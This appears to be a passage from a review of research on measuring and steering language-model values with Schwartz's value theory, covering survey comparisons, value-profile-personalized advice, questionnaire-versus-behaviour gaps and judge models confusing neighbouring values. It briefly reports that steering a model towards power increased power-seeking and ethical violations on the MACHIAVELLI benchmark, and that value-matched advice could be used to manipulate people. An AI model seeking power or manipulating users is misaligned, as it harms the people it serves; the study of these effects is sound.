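The designers inferred value priorities from the opinions in the polls by assuming that an opinion expresses the same values whoever holds it. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made a similar assumption on a much larger scale. It compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the latest wave of the World Values Survey, using 242 of the survey's questions on subjects such as religion, politics and the economy. Each question had a weight of +1, −1 or 0 for each of Schwartz's ten values, which determined whether the answer counted for the value, against it or not at all.

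Schwartz, Caprara and colleagues found that people who gave security higher priority tended to favour equality more in post-communist countries but less elsewhere. A security score that gives agreement with equality a fixed weight, whether positive or negative, will therefore be misleading in some countries.

The scores also seem to include people's overall rating level. The researchers sorted the respondents into five types, and one type, with 24% of them, scored low on all ten values, which could not happen if the scores measured only relative priorities. This makes the main comparison hard to interpret. The leading commercial models were on average 0.98 from the human mean, compared with 0.53 for a typical person, but part of that gap may come from how models use rating scales.

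*Do LLMs Have Values?* also proposes a way to find which of four methods is the least demanding one that can move each value. The methods are a prompt, step-by-step reasoning, fine-tuning and full retraining. The researchers made predictions for ten values in two small models and checked them on other data, where 14 of the 20 predictions (70%) were correct. But a prompt was enough in 17 of the 20 cases, so always recommending a prompt would have been correct 85% of the time. The researchers set the targets themselves, such as a power score of 0.85, rather than taking them from the survey.

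### Advice that follows a person's profile

In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured the value priorities of a nationally representative sample of 959 Americans with the 57-item PVQ and centred the scores. They then picked 152 profiles that differed as much as possible and tested whether a model's advice could reflect them.

For each request, a language model rates how relevant each of the 19 narrower values is (0, 0.5 or 1). The system multiplies each rating by the person's centred score for that value and selects the two values with the highest products. Suppose a man asks whether to leave a steady job to travel. Stimulation and personal security are fully relevant, and his scores for them are 0.8 and 0.3. Achievement is half relevant, and his score is 1.0. The products are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, so the advice should emphasize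 stimulation and achievement. If a relevant value has a negative score, the system prompts the model to give it less weight.

The researchers tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Some versions used activation steering, which adds directions like those of Han and colleagues to the model's activations as it generates text, or used DPO to train a small add-on for each value. The table shows how closely the order of values in the advice matched the order in the person's profile (1 is a perfect match), and how a GPT-4o judge rated the reasoning.

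| What the model received | Match with the profile | Logical quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| The full value profile | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| The selected values | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| The selected values and activation steering | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| The selected values and trained add-ons | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Demographic details added almost nothing, as one would expect if people in the same group differ widely in their priorities. Selecting the relevant values worked better than giving the model all 19. The match was worst for people who put self-enhancement values such as power first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these priorities conflict with models' caring, cautious default manner.

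GPT-4o-mini produced the figures for the match, but human readers saw a much smaller effect. In a separate test, 51 people rated from 1 to 6 how strongly answers expressed particular values. The two selected values averaged 4.62 when the prompt mentioned them and 4.44 when the model had no information about the person.

Here the survey supplied each person's relative priorities. The designers assumed that good advice reflects those priorities, which is a moral choice as well as a technical one. But a man who cares a great deal about status may be better served by a friend who asks about his family. The study measured whether the advice matched the profile, not whether people wanted such advice or benefited from it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that advice that matches someone's values is likely to be more persuasive, so a company or political campaign could use the same profile to manipulate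 that person.

The system's test set has 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict. The values in each pair come from different higher-order values, but they can still be neighbours on the circle, such as self-direction and tolerance. A language model could still write a story in which these two clash, so neighbours can conflict in a particular situation.

### Whether the models learned the theory from text

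Schwartz's articles and questionnaires are widely available, so language models were probably trained on many of them. A model that appears to have human-like values may only be reproducing a theory it memorized. This objection applies most to Kim and colleagues' results, because their prompts named the values. It applies less to the answers Han and colleagues collected, because those prompts contained no instruction about values. But GPT-4o-mini, which labeled those answers by the values they expressed, was probably trained on material about the theory too.

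A defender can reply that learning from text is not a fault in itself. A model that learns from novels and online arguments that people who value obedience seldom value independence has learned something true about people. The objection holds only if the model learned this pattern from descriptions of the theory.

The two possibilities lead to different predictions where people's values differ from the theory. In poorer countries, for example, openness to change is more closely associated with self-enhancement than it is in richer ones. A model that had learned from how people write might reproduce this difference when asked to answer as people from various countries, while one that was repeating the theory would produce the same circle for all of them. None of these studies made that comparison.

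### Questionnaires and behaviour

A model's questionnaire answers may also be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The ten models in the conflict study showed different priorities in the scenarios than on the questionnaire. Results can also depend on how a task is worded. When Zheng and colleagues rephrased the card-sorting instructions for GPT-5.1, its average sorts under the different wordings correlated at only 0.10 at the lower randomness setting and 0.30 at the higher one.

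Han and colleagues' steering experiments suggest that ratings are easier to change than free text. Adding a value's spontaneous direction to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's activations raised its score for that value by 1.86 points on the PVQ's six-point scale, or 37% of the range. When the model answered in its own words and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 10, the increase was 1.03 points, or about 10% of the range. The scales are not strictly comparable, but a developer who checked only the questionnaire would probably overestimate the effect.

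The same experiments provide the best evidence against the objection. Han and colleagues tested the directions on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that measures power-seeking and ethical violations. Steering towards power increased both, and steering towards benevolence reduced them. The directions that changed questionnaire scores also changed behaviour in a quite different task.

People's questionnaire answers also differ from their actions, as Skimina and colleagues found when they studied everyday acts. But researchers have retested people and compared their scores with reported behaviour. They cannot assume that the same scores mean the same thing for a model, so they need to check the model's scores against the behaviour they care about.

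### Confusing neighbouring values

Many of these studies rely on a language model to judge which values a text expresses. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values. Twenty models ranked the three values that each text expressed most clearly. The correct value came first 68% of the time and was among the three 89% of the time. Neighbours of the correct value on the circle accounted for 51% of the errors, about twice as many as chance would produce, and opposites for only 6%.

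The errors often went in one direction. Models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. For example, they might label a demand for equal access to medicine as benevolence. A judge with this bias would count part of an increase in universalism as an increase in benevolence. The two neighbouring values would then seem to rise together, as the circle predicts, even if only universalism had changed.

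Some of these texts are hard for people too. Two human annotators, who had definitions and examples, chose the same value only 62% of the time. But ambiguity explains little of the problem, because the models were right only 71% of the time on texts where both annotators agreed with the official label. The lack of definitions may explain more. Chetvergov and colleagues gave the models only the names of the values, while Poole and Jahanbakhsh gave their judge a definition of each one. The Russian study did not test whether definitions would reduce the confusion.

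Human readers can check whether an apparent side effect is real. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's test, readers saw the two selected values become slightly stronger but noticed no overall change in the other values relevant to the scenario (an average difference of 0.01 points). Those other values could include neighbours and opposites of the selected ones, so increases in some may have cancelled out decreases in others. Reporting the neighbours and opposites separately would show whether this happened.
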